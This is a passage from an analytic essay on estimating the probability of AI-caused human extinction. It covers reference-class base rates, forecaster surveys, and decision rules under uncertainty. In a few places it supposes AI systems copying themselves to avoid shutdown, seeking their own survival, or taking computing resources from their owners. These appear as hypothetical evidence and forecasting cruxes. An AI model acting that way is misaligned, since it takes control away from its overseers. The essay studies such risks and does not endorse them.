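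When the leave-one-out test shows that the result depends heavily on one estimate, that estimate may be wrong, or it may be the only relevant one. In the second case, dropping it because it stands out would be a mistake. The test shows where the disagreement lies, but the analyst still has to argue directly for or against that estimate's reference class.

An analyst can test whether definitions cause the spread by keeping the data fixed and replacing one reasonable definition with another. For example, switching known threats to their per-event rate removes almost half the log-odds gap between the highest and lowest classes, and using all primates instead of only humans changes a species rate 450-fold. Collecting more data reduces sampling error but not these differences.

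A cut-off for I² cannot replace these tests. A journal that rejected every pooled result with an I² above 75% would accept the five-class table if the standard errors were a factor of 10, because I² is then only 54%. It would also accept the average of the car defects and the extinct species, which has an I² of zero. But it would reject most meta-analyses of disease prevalence, even when every study measured the same thing. Cochrane tells reviewers to avoid simple thresholds, partly because I² is uncertain when there are few studies.

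### Does AI extinction have a reference class?

The five-class table fails all five tests, but another collection of reference classes might do better. Some critics think no collection could work, because the choice of reference class is arbitrary.

In 2007 the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that every interpretation of probability faces the reference class problem. A frequency depends on the class in which it is measured, and a propensity (the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome) depends on which features define the set-up.

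*Reference class problem and probabilities in the individual case* (2023) builds on Hájek's work to argue that treating probabilities as credences, or degrees of belief, doesn't solve the reference class problem, because we still need to know which objective facts should constrain our credences. A person can hold a belief about a single case, such as that J. Doe had a 5% chance of dying in 2000, but others could still ask why that person didn't use the death rate for Americans over 75, or the one for all Americans.

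If Hájek is right, the reference class problem is not unique to AI. Car insurers face it too and still set premiums, so the problem alone is not a reason to reject probability estimates about AI. A critic has to show that it is much worse for AI than for car insurance.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that AI extinction has no reference class because it is unlike any other event, but they add that this is a difference of degree. Past experience is a very reliable guide to coin tosses. Estimates of the risk of a car accident might vary by 20% depending on the data, which insurers can tolerate. Geopolitical events are harder to predict, and extinction from AI is harder still. The five-class table supports this ranking, since its estimates vary by a factor of 7,600.

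They make an exception for asteroids because they think researchers can estimate the risk of an impact causing human extinction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics connects an impact's size to its frequency and effects. Nothing comparable connects today's AI incidents to human extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using AI risk forecasts, but not to the forecasts as academic work or as a help to private companies. A government that restricts people's freedom has to justify this to those it harms, such as companies that would lose money if it limited the open release of AI models. The government can't do that with an unexplained number. Pooling several people's numbers may not help, because the forecasters might share biases.

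They also doubt that a good track record could show whose small probabilities to trust. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and another knows them too but never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that if the two forecasters answer different questions, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to identify the better one reliably. Far fewer are needed if both answer the same questions, because the luck of getting easy or hard ones cancels out. A similar calculation then gives roughly 100,000. But that is still more than 100 times the number of questions in the Metaculus comparison of averaging rules, so their practical point stands, and no existing record could show whether 0.087% or 0.70% is the better estimate.

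Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against a government that would quote 0.087% as the reason for a law, but weaker as a case for leaving probabilities out of policy altogether. Doing nothing also imposes a risk on people who haven't agreed to it, and a government would have to justify that choice to them too. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past catastrophes and technical breakthroughs can offer qualitative insights. A government that uses such insights to rank AI against pandemics is still comparing, less openly, how likely and how harmful they are.

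Freitas-Groff answers the charge of reference-class tennis by saying that some classes are more plausible than others. This answer works only if people can argue productively about which ones. His exchange with the reader who proposed other human species as a class is an encouraging example. He basically agreed with the comparison, and he put more weight on the existing species class instead of adding a new one. He gave a reason for the change, which others can dispute. An average with equal weights leaves no room for this kind of argument, and people can still influence it by adding or splitting classes.

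Bayesians have a more general reply to critics who reject all such numbers, which is that decisions imply probabilities anyway. Suppose a programme would halve the chance that AI kills eight billion people, and that a government values each life at $1 million. If p is the probability of extinction without the programme, the expected benefit is half of p times $8,000 trillion. The programme is worth its cost if

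p > cost / $4,000 trillion

All the figures are invented, but they show how a decision implies a view of the risk. If the programme costs $10 billion, the threshold is 0.00025%, or 1 in 400,000. A government that accepts these values but rejects the programme is acting as if the risk were lower than that, even if it never states a probability. All five estimates in the table are above the threshold, so a range of probabilities is enough for this decision and the government doesn't need to pool them.

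If the programme costs $10 trillion, the threshold is 0.25%. The estimates for newly capable species and previous technologies are above it, and the other three are below. The programme is therefore justified under the linear pool of 0.70% but not under the geometric mean of 0.087%. The Bayesians are right that a government has to act on some view of the probability, but their argument doesn't require that view to come from an average of the five classes. The decision depends on which class AI most resembles.

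## Can forecasters' judgement decide how much weight each class deserves?

Nobody can look up which class AI most resembles, so the weights have to come from someone's judgement. Forecasters and AI researchers are the obvious people to ask, but their judgement can't yet settle the weights. Their probabilities of extinction from AI are spread more widely than the five base rates, and no group has a record that justifies trusting it more than the others, because their record covers AI progress, which is a poor guide to who is right about extinction.

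There is also a practical problem, because the surveys below all collected final probabilities rather than weights. Those probabilities mix the choice of reference class with everything else a person believes about AI.

### Current forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy that makes forecasts about AI every month. Its ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked about the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within any five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results for two scenarios. If progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the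 best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median forecasts for those years are 1%, 5% and 10%.

The rapid scenario is closer to what the earlier calculations estimate, since they assume that superhuman AI exists. But the outcomes differ, and killing a tenth of humanity is much easier than killing everyone. The panel also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. Some experts argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to disaster that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others saw the main non-AI dangers as separate. One expert may therefore count an AI-assisted pandemic as an AI catastrophe when another would not.

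A looser definition of catastrophe gives much higher probabilities. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study, published in June 2026, in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of AI risk and judged that 18 had more than a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic. Catastrophe here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, whereas LEAP's threshold is about 800 million deaths.

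The highest recent estimates come from people who work on AI safety. In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. The question did not specify AI as the cause, and respondents understood "disempowerment" differently. One put extinction alone below 10%, and another did not count futures in which human preferences still have a major influence.

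People who think the risk is negligible seldom make a career of reducing it, so this group would lean towards high estimates even if the true risk were low. The organisers acknowledge this, and a critic added that the guest list favoured one cluster of opinion within the field and left out much of the rest. An analyst can use the 25% as a measure of what these 59 people think, but not as the view of AI experts in general.

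### The 2022 tournament

The disagreement goes back to at least 2022. From June to October that year, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various risks. Participants made their own forecasts, discussed them in teams and could win money for persuading others. The medians below are from the write-up of the AI results by Rose Hadshar and the institute. Catastrophe has almost the same definition as in LEAP, and extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000.

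| AI risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction (people who also took a follow-up survey) | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction if AGI arrives by 2070 (same people) | 1% | 6% |

The medians for extinction are 18% and 25% of the medians for catastrophe. If the same ratios held for LEAP's rapid scenario, its 10% would imply a roughly 2% chance of extinction. This conversion is rough because the panels and years differ.

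Individual answers varied far more than the medians. Across superforecasters and experts, the 5th percentile for extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th was 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. Those percentiles are 5.8 units of log-odds apart, while the highest and lowest base rates among the five classes are 3.9 apart. Averaging the forecasts would therefore raise the same questions as averaging the base rates.

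The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that months of discussion changed few people's minds, even among the most active participants. Some participants blamed the format, which relied on written comments that could go unanswered for more than a week. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Two other findings suggest that the estimates partly reflect something besides AI. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, so a general outlook on the world probably affects all three. And in a separate survey of the public, the median answer to a question about human extinction was about six orders of magnitude lower when the institute asked for odds and included examples of very unlikely events than when it asked for a percentage. Wording probably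 affects specialists less, but the tournament did not test this.

The institute tried to identify the better long-range forecasters without waiting until 2100. It used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts. The top fifth of AI experts by this measure gave a median extinction risk of 0.24%, far below the 3% for all AI experts. The top fifth of superforecasters gave 0.088%.

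An analyst could use these scores to decide whom to trust, which would favour the classes with low rates. I would give the scores little weight, partly because the top group of experts had only five members. Hadshar also points out that superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group that has spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other.

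### A dispute about reference classes

In April and May 2023, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, to find out why they disagreed about the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. This meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's from 25% to 20%. Several people said their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard.

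Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap. Different expectations for the next few years also explain little of it. The participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A typical pair of opponents expected the answer to narrow the gap between them only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

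Much of the disagreement came from where the two groups started. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely. The worried group started from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. These are rival reference classes, so asking the two groups to set the weights would repeat the dispute.

They also disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worried participant expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. Both groups, however, gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were also fairly close. The worried group's median was 40%, and the sceptics' 30%, for a broader set of very bad outcomes that included extinction, a halving of the population and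 very low well-being.

This resembles the choice between Freitas-Groff's biological and computational timescales for newly capable species. Someone who prefers the biological timescale could agree that AI resembles a new species and still forecast 0.12% by 2100, so forecasters' weights on the species class would not reveal their disagreement about the timescale.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar divide among 111 AI experts. In one cluster of beliefs, AI is a tool, like other software, that people can control and switch off if it misbehaves. In the other, future AI is an uncontrollable agent, more like a species than a tool. Roughly speaking, experts with the first set of beliefs would put their weight on past inventions and product defects, and those with the second on newly capable species.

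The less worried experts were also less familiar with AI safety ideas. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only its name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. Field suggests that explaining such concepts better would help. It might, but the correlation could also arise because people who are already worried read more about safety. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship, so the survey can't show how common each view is.

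### The weights behind a forecast

A single forecast can't determine the weights behind it, because with five classes there are four weights to find (the fifth is whatever remains). For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. A linear pool gives 1% with 36% of the weight on previous technologies and 64% on known threats, but also with 21% on previous technologies and 79% on newly capable species. Two people with these weights would give the same forecast but disagree about whether AI is more like an asteroid or a new species.

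No set of weights can produce the experts' 6%, because a weighted average can't exceed the highest of the five estimates, 2.78%. The experts must be using other evidence or a higher rate from within a class. If they use the 50% rate for large animals that died out after humans arrived, and a rate of zero for every other class, a forecast of 6% implies a weight of 12% on that comparison. The worried group's 20% in the 2023 study would imply 40%, and the sceptics' 0.12% would imply 0.24%. These figures only illustrate the method, since the outcomes are not identical and none of these people said they had reasoned this way.

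### Who has been right so far?

Forecasters have recently predicted AI progress poorly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In December 2024, for example, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would first solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

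The tournament's own questions show the same pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
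| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Each ratio is a likelihood ratio in favour of the experts. All four results mostly reflect one fact, that language models improved faster than people expected, so together they are probably only slightly stronger evidence than a single row. If the results were independent, multiplying the ratios would give about 65 to 1, which would be strong evidence.

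Some forecasts were accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a survey whose median forecast for the score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. The same survey's forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 percentage points too low. In the tournament, superforecasters and experts both overestimated progress in climate technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual members of both groups failed to beat a simple rule that assumed no change.

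Even if one group clearly forecast AI progress better, that would not show which group is right about extinction. An extinction forecast multiplies the chance that superhuman AI arrives by the chance that it kills everyone if it does. Faster progress mainly raises the chance of arrival. In the 2023 study, the sceptics already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If all of the risk comes from such AI, raising that to 100% would move their 0.12% forecast only to about 0.13%.

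In the 2022 tournament, assuming that AGI would arrive by 2070 raised the superforecasters' extinction estimate from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Timelines mattered proportionally more to the superforecasters, so the gap between the groups narrowed from a factor of about nine to six. Most of the disagreement was about what happens after AGI arrives, which no benchmark result can test.

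The speed of progress still matters somewhat for the second part. LEAP's experts gave a fivefold higher risk by 2100 in the rapid scenario, partly because society would have less time to adapt. Someone who underestimated what AI could do in mathematics may also underestimate what it could do in a conflict with humans. This is a reason to raise low estimates somewhat, but we can't work out from it by how much.

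In the tournament data, the institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the various risks by 2100. More questions will have answers in 2030, but most of these will also concern events far less extreme than extinction.

### Asking language models

Researchers have tested this kind of weighting on language models, which can also make forecasts. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tried 38 prompts on 100 questions about topics such as elections, weather and share prices. In one prompt, they told the model to think of several reference classes, estimate a probability for each, and combine the estimates, weighting each by how informative its class was about the case.

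This prompt improved the Brier score by only 0.004 compared with a plain request for a forecast, a difference that could easily be chance. The models' average scores were between 0.21 and 0.23, while answering 50% to every question would score 0.25. Prompts that asked for a single base rate improved the score by 0.011 to 0.014, but these gains were not statistically significant in the main analysis. A prompt that told the models to start with a prior and update it by Bayes' rule made their scores significantly worse, by 0.030.

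This test included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now more than two years old, and current models might use the instructions better. A new test would still need questions that can be answered within a reasonable time. It could show whether a model chooses sensible weights for elections, which have many past cases, but not for extinction.

### Counting the base rates twice

Forecasters have already taken base rates into account, so pooling their forecasts with the base rates would count some of the same evidence twice. Superforecasters usually start from base rates, and the worried group in the 2023 study started from the extinction of large mammals, which also provides more than half of the rates in Freitas-Groff's species class.

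Suppose a forecaster starts from a base rate of 0.1%, considers evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, and arrives at 1%. An analyst then averages the 1% with the original 0.1% on the log-odds scale and gets 0.32%. This counts the base rate twice and the evidence only once, which halves the evidence's effect. Multiplying the two odds as if they were independent is even worse and gives 0.001%.

The correct method is to separate the forecaster's update from their starting probability. Dividing the final odds by the starting odds recovers the likelihood ratio of 10, which the analyst can apply to a different prior. The result is 6.6% if the prior is the linear pool of 0.70%, and 0.86% if it is the geometric mean of 0.087%. This works only if forecasters report their starting probabilities, but the surveys above collected final ones.

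Forecasts also overlap with each other. The tournament gave its participants a list of seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%. The safety leaders have read many of the same arguments and discussed them together. If their errors had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented figure), 59 of them would provide about as much information as two independent forecasters, by the same formula used for the nine megafauna rates.

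An analyst can also count the same evidence twice when choosing weights. If they give the species class extra weight because AI systems may pursue their own goals, they cannot use that fact again to raise the pooled probability, just as J. Doe's age could count only once. An analyst who chooses weights that reproduce the superforecasters' 1% also cannot cite the match as evidence that history supports their forecast.

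## What should a defensible synthesis report?

If nobody can supply reliable weights, an analyst who compiles base rates should show readers how much the answer depends on the weights chosen. Freitas-Groff's summary does some of this. For each class, it gives a range, two averages, and reasons for and against using the class, with a colour scale showing how credible he finds the class. He also invites readers to copy his spreadsheet and try other weights. But he doesn't give standard errors or a prediction interval, or check how the overall averages change when a class is left out.

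The format below adds these, with figures that again only illustrate the method.

### The format, filled in

The report should begin by defining the single quantity it estimates, which here is the probability that superhuman AI causes the death of every human within 50 years of its arrival. This probability excludes takeovers that leave some humans alive and does not account for the chance that such AI never arrives.

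Each class then gets its own row.

| Reference class | Geometric mean | Arithmetic mean | What we know about the error | Probable bias | Shared evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known extinction threats | 0.000365% | 0.00539% | Correcting the apparent period mistakes would lower the geometric mean about fourfold | Too low | Both bioweapon entries use one power law, and such weapons may also count as previous technologies |
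| Newly capable species | 0.524% | 6.69% | The choice of comparison group can change a rate 450-fold | Unclear | Nine of 17 rates come from one fossil record |
| Current AI systems | 0.139% | 0.0718% | Replacing the zeros with one in a billion a year would give 0.00007% | Unclear | AI systems are also products and inventions |
| Product defects | 0.0645% | 2.29% | Rates span more than nine orders of magnitude | Unclear | Five of 15 rates assume the same one-in-a-million chance of death |
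| Previous technologies | 2.78% | 3.94% | For nine categories, the 95% interval is 0.005% to 24% | Too high | All three rates use the same record of no extinctions |

An analyst can pool rates within a class if they measure the same thing. The three rates for previous technologies are different counts of one history, so averaging them is reasonable. Product recalls and deaths of individual users are different outcomes, so a better version of the table would give them separate rows. The table should include both means because they can be far apart, as they are for newly capable species, where they differ by a factor of 13.

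By default, a synthesis should not pool across classes. An analyst who does give an overall figure should publish the following results with it.

| Result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Range of the five estimates | 0.000365% to 2.78% |
| 95% prediction interval for a new class | 0.000003% to 96% |
| Mixture of the five classes, 20% weight each | Mean 0.70%, median 0.139% |
| The same mixture, using arithmetic means inside classes | Mean 2.60% |
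| Hierarchical model, with AI as a new class | Median 0.087%, mean 0.5% to 11% depending on the prior for τ |
| Mixture mean with one class left out | 0.18% to 0.88% |
| Geometric mean of odds with one class left out | 0.036% to 0.34% |

The last two rows depend on different classes. Leaving out previous technologies cuts the mixture mean to 0.18%, while leaving out any other class raises it slightly. The geometric mean changes most when known threats are left out. A reader who distrusts one class can therefore see whether their doubt affects the figure they plan to use.

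In a short summary, the analyst could write that history suggests a risk between 1 in 274,000 and 1 in 36, depending on which past events one compares AI to, and that these comparisons cannot rule out a much higher or lower risk. Someone who finds all five comparisons equally convincing should use 0.70% to calculate expected losses, though four-fifths of that figure comes from the comparison with past inventions.

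### Mixtures, sets of probabilities and scenarios

A weighted mixture is practical because it produces one number that anyone can put into a cost-benefit calculation. But people soon quote that number without its weights. Someone who reads "0.70%" in a newspaper cannot know that it would be 0.18% if one reference class were left out.

Another approach is to keep a set of probabilities without choosing one. Statisticians call this imprecise probability, and Peter Walley published a book on it in 1991. He interprets the ends of the range as betting prices. Suppose a ticket pays $1 million if superhuman AI kills everyone, and assume the payout could still be collected. With a range of 0.000365% to 2.78%, a person would buy the ticket for up to $3.65 and sell it for $27,800 or more. At prices in between, they would do neither.

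The person updates the set by applying Bayes' rule to every probability in it. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 changes the range to between 0.00365% and 22%, which is as wide in log-odds as before.

Even vague views about the weights can greatly narrow the set of possible priors. If the analyst gives each class at least 10% of the weight and leaves the other 50% open, the mixture mean must lie between 0.35% and 1.7%, a fivefold range instead of a 7,600-fold one. Most of the 0.35% comes from previous technologies, which contribute 0.28% even at their minimum weight, so a critic of that class would reject the lower limit.

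Sets of probabilities have two main drawbacks. Some decisions depend on where in the range the probability lies, and the set alone doesn't settle those. And a person who starts with a range of exactly 0 to 100% can never narrow it, because evidence cannot move a probability of 0 or 1.

A third option is to report separate scenarios, such as a risk of 0.5% if superhuman AI resembles a new species and 2.8% if it resembles a threatening invention. Scenarios are easy to understand, and people can debate each one separately. But readers may treat them all as equally likely or choose the one they already believed. Scenarios work best when they all lead to the same decision, or when people expect to learn soon which one they are in.

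### Does a range give any guidance?

A common complaint about ranges is that nobody can act on them. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude*, the economist Manski (2018) recalls that when he presented early results as ranges in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman objected that clients need a single number.

One of Manski's examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which gives Congress a single figure for how a bill will affect the budget. In 2017 the office predicted that a bill to repeal parts of Obamacare would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. It acknowledged that the estimate was uncertain but gave no range. Manski suggests publishing a low and a high figure, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles, with a point estimate between them if the office must provide one.

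He argues that false precision harms policy because officials who believe a number is accurate won't see the value of further research or of hedging. He also finds little evidence that the public can't cope with uncertainty. Pretending to be certain can lead to a worse decision, even though it makes deciding simpler.

Manski (2019) makes a related criticism of random-effects averages in *Meta-Analysis for Medical Decisions*, arguing that it is unclear why a doctor choosing a treatment should care about the mean of a hypothetical population of studies.

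Manski has also shown that elementary decision theory can guide choices when only a range is available. One rule he has studied, minimax regret, picks the option whose worst possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the result of a choice and that of the best choice available. The rule can be applied to the invented $10 trillion programme that halves the risk of extinction, with each life valued at $1 million.

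- If the true risk is 0.000365%, the benefit is about $15 billion, so funding the programme wastes almost $10 trillion.
- If the true risk is 2.78%, the benefit is $111 trillion, so refusing to fund it forgoes about $101 trillion after costs.

The worst regret from refusing is about ten times the worst regret from funding, so the rule favours funding. If benefits are proportional to spending, the best choice is to spend 91% of the full budget.

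So a range can guide a decision, although this rule depends heavily on the top of the range. If the government drops the estimate based on previous technologies because it is probably too high, the top falls to 0.524% and the government would spend only 52% of the budget under the rule.

### Using several models

People who build detailed models of AI risk face a similar choice between one number and many. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts, who mostly agreed that the field will need several models and shouldn't try to build a single unified one. The paper covers AI-assisted cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control. It does not discuss historical base rates, but much of its reasoning applies to them.

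It gives two reasons for using several models. First, different questions need different models, since a model that is good at showing whether a risk has crossed a limit may be poor at comparing safeguards. Second, when models with different assumptions agree, we can be more confident in the result, while disagreement shows which assumptions matter most.

Jackson and colleagues add that agreement on rankings may matter more for decisions than accurate numbers. Two models could give very different figures for yearly damage and still both rank safeguard A above safeguard B. Reference classes rarely help with such rankings, because a base rate doesn't show how harm comes about. For example, the record of past inventions gives no reason to prefer stricter testing of AI over limits on its autonomy.

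The paper suggests Bayesian model averaging as one way to combine models. This is a weighted mixture in which the data update the weights, as in Davidson's forecast of AGI. Weather forecasters can do this well because they find out every day which models were right. Nobody can score models of human extinction this way, so the weights stay close to where the analyst set them.

### Weights without outcomes

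Evidence about less extreme events might help. Jackson and colleagues suggest validating parts of a model, for example by comparing its assumptions with trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers. An analyst could similarly check how well the curves that Freitas-Groff fitted to data up to 2022 predict the AI-related deaths recorded since. A curve that failed on small incidents would deserve little trust at eight billion deaths, though extrapolating that far would be an enormous step even if the curve had predicted the small incidents well.

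Analysts could also look for early signs that AI resembles one class more than another. Suppose AI agents begin taking computing resources from their owners, and this is four times as likely (an invented figure) if newly capable species are the right guide as it is if any other class is. The weight on the species class then rises from 20% to 50%, and the weight on each of the others falls to 12.5%. The mixture mean falls from 0.70% to 0.63%, because the species class takes weight from previous technologies, which have a higher rate. If the analyst instead uses arithmetic means inside each class, the same evidence raises the mixture mean from 2.6% to 4.1%. The analyst therefore has to decide how to average inside the classes before using evidence to choose between them.

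The workshop also discussed internal checks, such as varying each input to see how far the result moves. These can expose a fragile model, but a stable model may still be wrong. A more modest proposal is to list every assumption, with the evidence for it and the events that should trigger a review. Each row of the class table could have such a list. The species row, for example, would need revising if palaeontologists changed their estimate of how many large animals died out after humans arrived.

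### Combining base rates with a model of how AI could cause a catastrophe

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project (MTAIR) tried to put an inside view and an outside view into one interactive model. The inside view is Joe Carlsmith's chain of six steps to an existential catastrophe, with step probabilities that multiply to about 5%. The outside view consists of broader considerations, including what humans did to other species, the poor record of past predictions of doom, and people's tendency to overestimate what new technologies will do.

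Users rate how strongly these considerations point towards catastrophe, and the model takes a weighted average of the two views. The builders acknowledged that this solution was simple and that merging the views more deeply seemed practically impossible. Participants at a later workshop recommended weighting the two views equally, which would give the outside view more weight than the model's default did.

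If we take the mixture mean of 0.70% as the outside view and Carlsmith's 5% as the inside view, equal weights give 2.9%, and giving the inside view three times as much weight gives 3.9%. But the two inputs are estimates of different things. Carlsmith's 5% includes outcomes that people survive, and it allows for the chance that nobody builds dangerous AI by 2070. The inputs also overlap, because the fate of other species is one reason people find some of Carlsmith's steps plausible.

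It may be better to treat the base rate as a prior and Carlsmith's argument as evidence. Going from 0.70% to 5% takes a likelihood ratio of about 7.5. People can then discuss whether arguments this persuasive are 7.5 times as common for technologies that would kill everyone as for technologies that would not. Someone who starts from the rate for known threats would need a ratio of about 14,000.

MTAIR also shows why a synthesis should report both the mean and the median. As in Bates's simulations, uncertainty about Carlsmith's six steps pulled the median risk down to about 0.75%, far below the mean of roughly 5%. If the builders had instead modeled survival as needing six things to go right, more uncertainty would have raised the median risk. A reader who saw only the median could conclude that ignorance makes AI safer or more dangerous, depending on the wording of the steps.

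### Which actions depend on the answer?

Often a decision maker only needs to know whether the risk is above some threshold. *The Economics of p(doom)* calculates one for the decision to develop AI that can do all economically valuable work. It imagines a planner who acts on behalf of everyone and compares two futures. In one, humans stay in charge and the economy grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, AI takes over, and there is a probability p that everyone dies immediately. If they survive, the economy grows by 30% a year. The planner is indifferent when

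p = 1 − W₀ / W₁

where W₀ is total welfare without the takeover and W₁ is total welfare if the takeover goes well. Future welfare is discounted at 3% a year. The answer depends mostly on a parameter θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

| θ | Highest extinction risk the planner accepts |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 (the paper's baseline) | 0.28% |
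| 2 | 0.001% |

One sentence in the paper gives the baseline result as 0.0028%, but its table and discussion support 0.28%.

A threshold of 0.28% divides the five classes the same way as the 0.25% threshold for the hypothetical $10 trillion programme. The planner would refuse to develop the AI only if it resembled a new species or a threatening invention.

But this threshold depends heavily on an assumption about today's consumption. When θ is 1.5, welfare in any year has an upper limit, and the paper's results imply that people today already enjoy 99.5% of it. Thirty per cent growth can therefore add very little, so the planner accepts little risk. The 99.5% comes from assuming that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which being alive is no better than being extinct. If it were only 100 times that level, the planner would accept a risk of up to 6.2%, which is higher than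 all five estimates in the table.

The paper also calculates how much the planner would pay to remove the risk, and this result is less sensitive to this assumption. With θ at 1, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. For smaller risks, the same formula gives the amounts below, assuming world consumption is a round $80 trillion a year.

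| Prior | Share of consumption worth paying each year | In dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000003% (bottom of the prediction interval) | 0.00006% | $50 million |
| 0.000365% (known threats) | 0.008% | $6 billion |
| 0.087% (geometric mean of odds) | 1.8% | $1.4 trillion |
| 0.70% (mixture mean) | 14% | $11 trillion |
| 2.78% (previous technologies) | 44% | $35 trillion |

These payments assume that the money would remove the whole risk. If it removed only a hundredth of the risk, the most worth paying would fall to roughly a hundredth as much, or slightly more at the highest risks. Even so, the table shows which actions depend on agreeing on a probability. A programme that removed the risk for $5 billion a year would be worth its cost under all five reference classes. The paper cites an estimate that the world spent far less, around $50 million, on reducing catastrophic AI risks in 2020. A ban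 that cost the world 5% of its consumption would be worth it only at the higher estimates, so its supporters would have to defend the species or invention comparison, or offer other evidence.

Some measures are worthwhile even if the extinction risk is negligible. Better defences against cyber attacks, for example, would have other benefits, so the case for them doesn't depend on a prior for extinction.

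### How much evidence would outweigh the prior?

Evidence about actual AI systems can matter more than the choice of prior, but how strong it has to be depends on the prior. The table shows the likelihood ratio that would bring each prior to a threshold of 1%.

| Starting prior | Change in the odds needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|
| 0.000003% (bottom of the prediction interval) | 340,000 times higher |
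| 0.000365% (known threats) | 2,800 times higher |
| 0.0013% (bottom of the confidence interval) | 770 times higher |
| 0.0645% (product defects) | 16 times higher |
| 0.139% (current AI systems) | 7 times higher |
| 0.524% (newly capable species) | 2 times higher |
| 2.78% (previous technologies) | 3 times lower |
| 5.5% (top of the confidence interval) | 6 times lower |
| 96% (top of the prediction interval) | 2,500 times lower |

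If researchers found evidence 16 times more likely in a world where AI will cause extinction than in one where it won't, four of the five reference classes would give a risk of at least 1%. People who disagreed about which of those four to use would then agree on whether to take any action that requires a risk of at least 1%. Only people who compare AI to known threats would still estimate a risk far below 1%.

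Very large likelihood ratios are hard to get. A ratio cannot exceed 1 divided by the probability of seeing the evidence if AI is harmless. Suppose testers catch an AI copying itself to avoid being shut down, and assume for illustration that one in five harmless AIs would do the same at some point. The likelihood ratio is then at most 5, which is enough to raise the species estimate above 1% but would raise a prior of 0.0013% to only 0.0065%. A ratio of 770 would require evidence that appears in at most 1 in 770 worlds where AI is harmless. Several weaker findings could combine to equal that strength, but only if they were largely independent, and different tests of one AI system usually are not.

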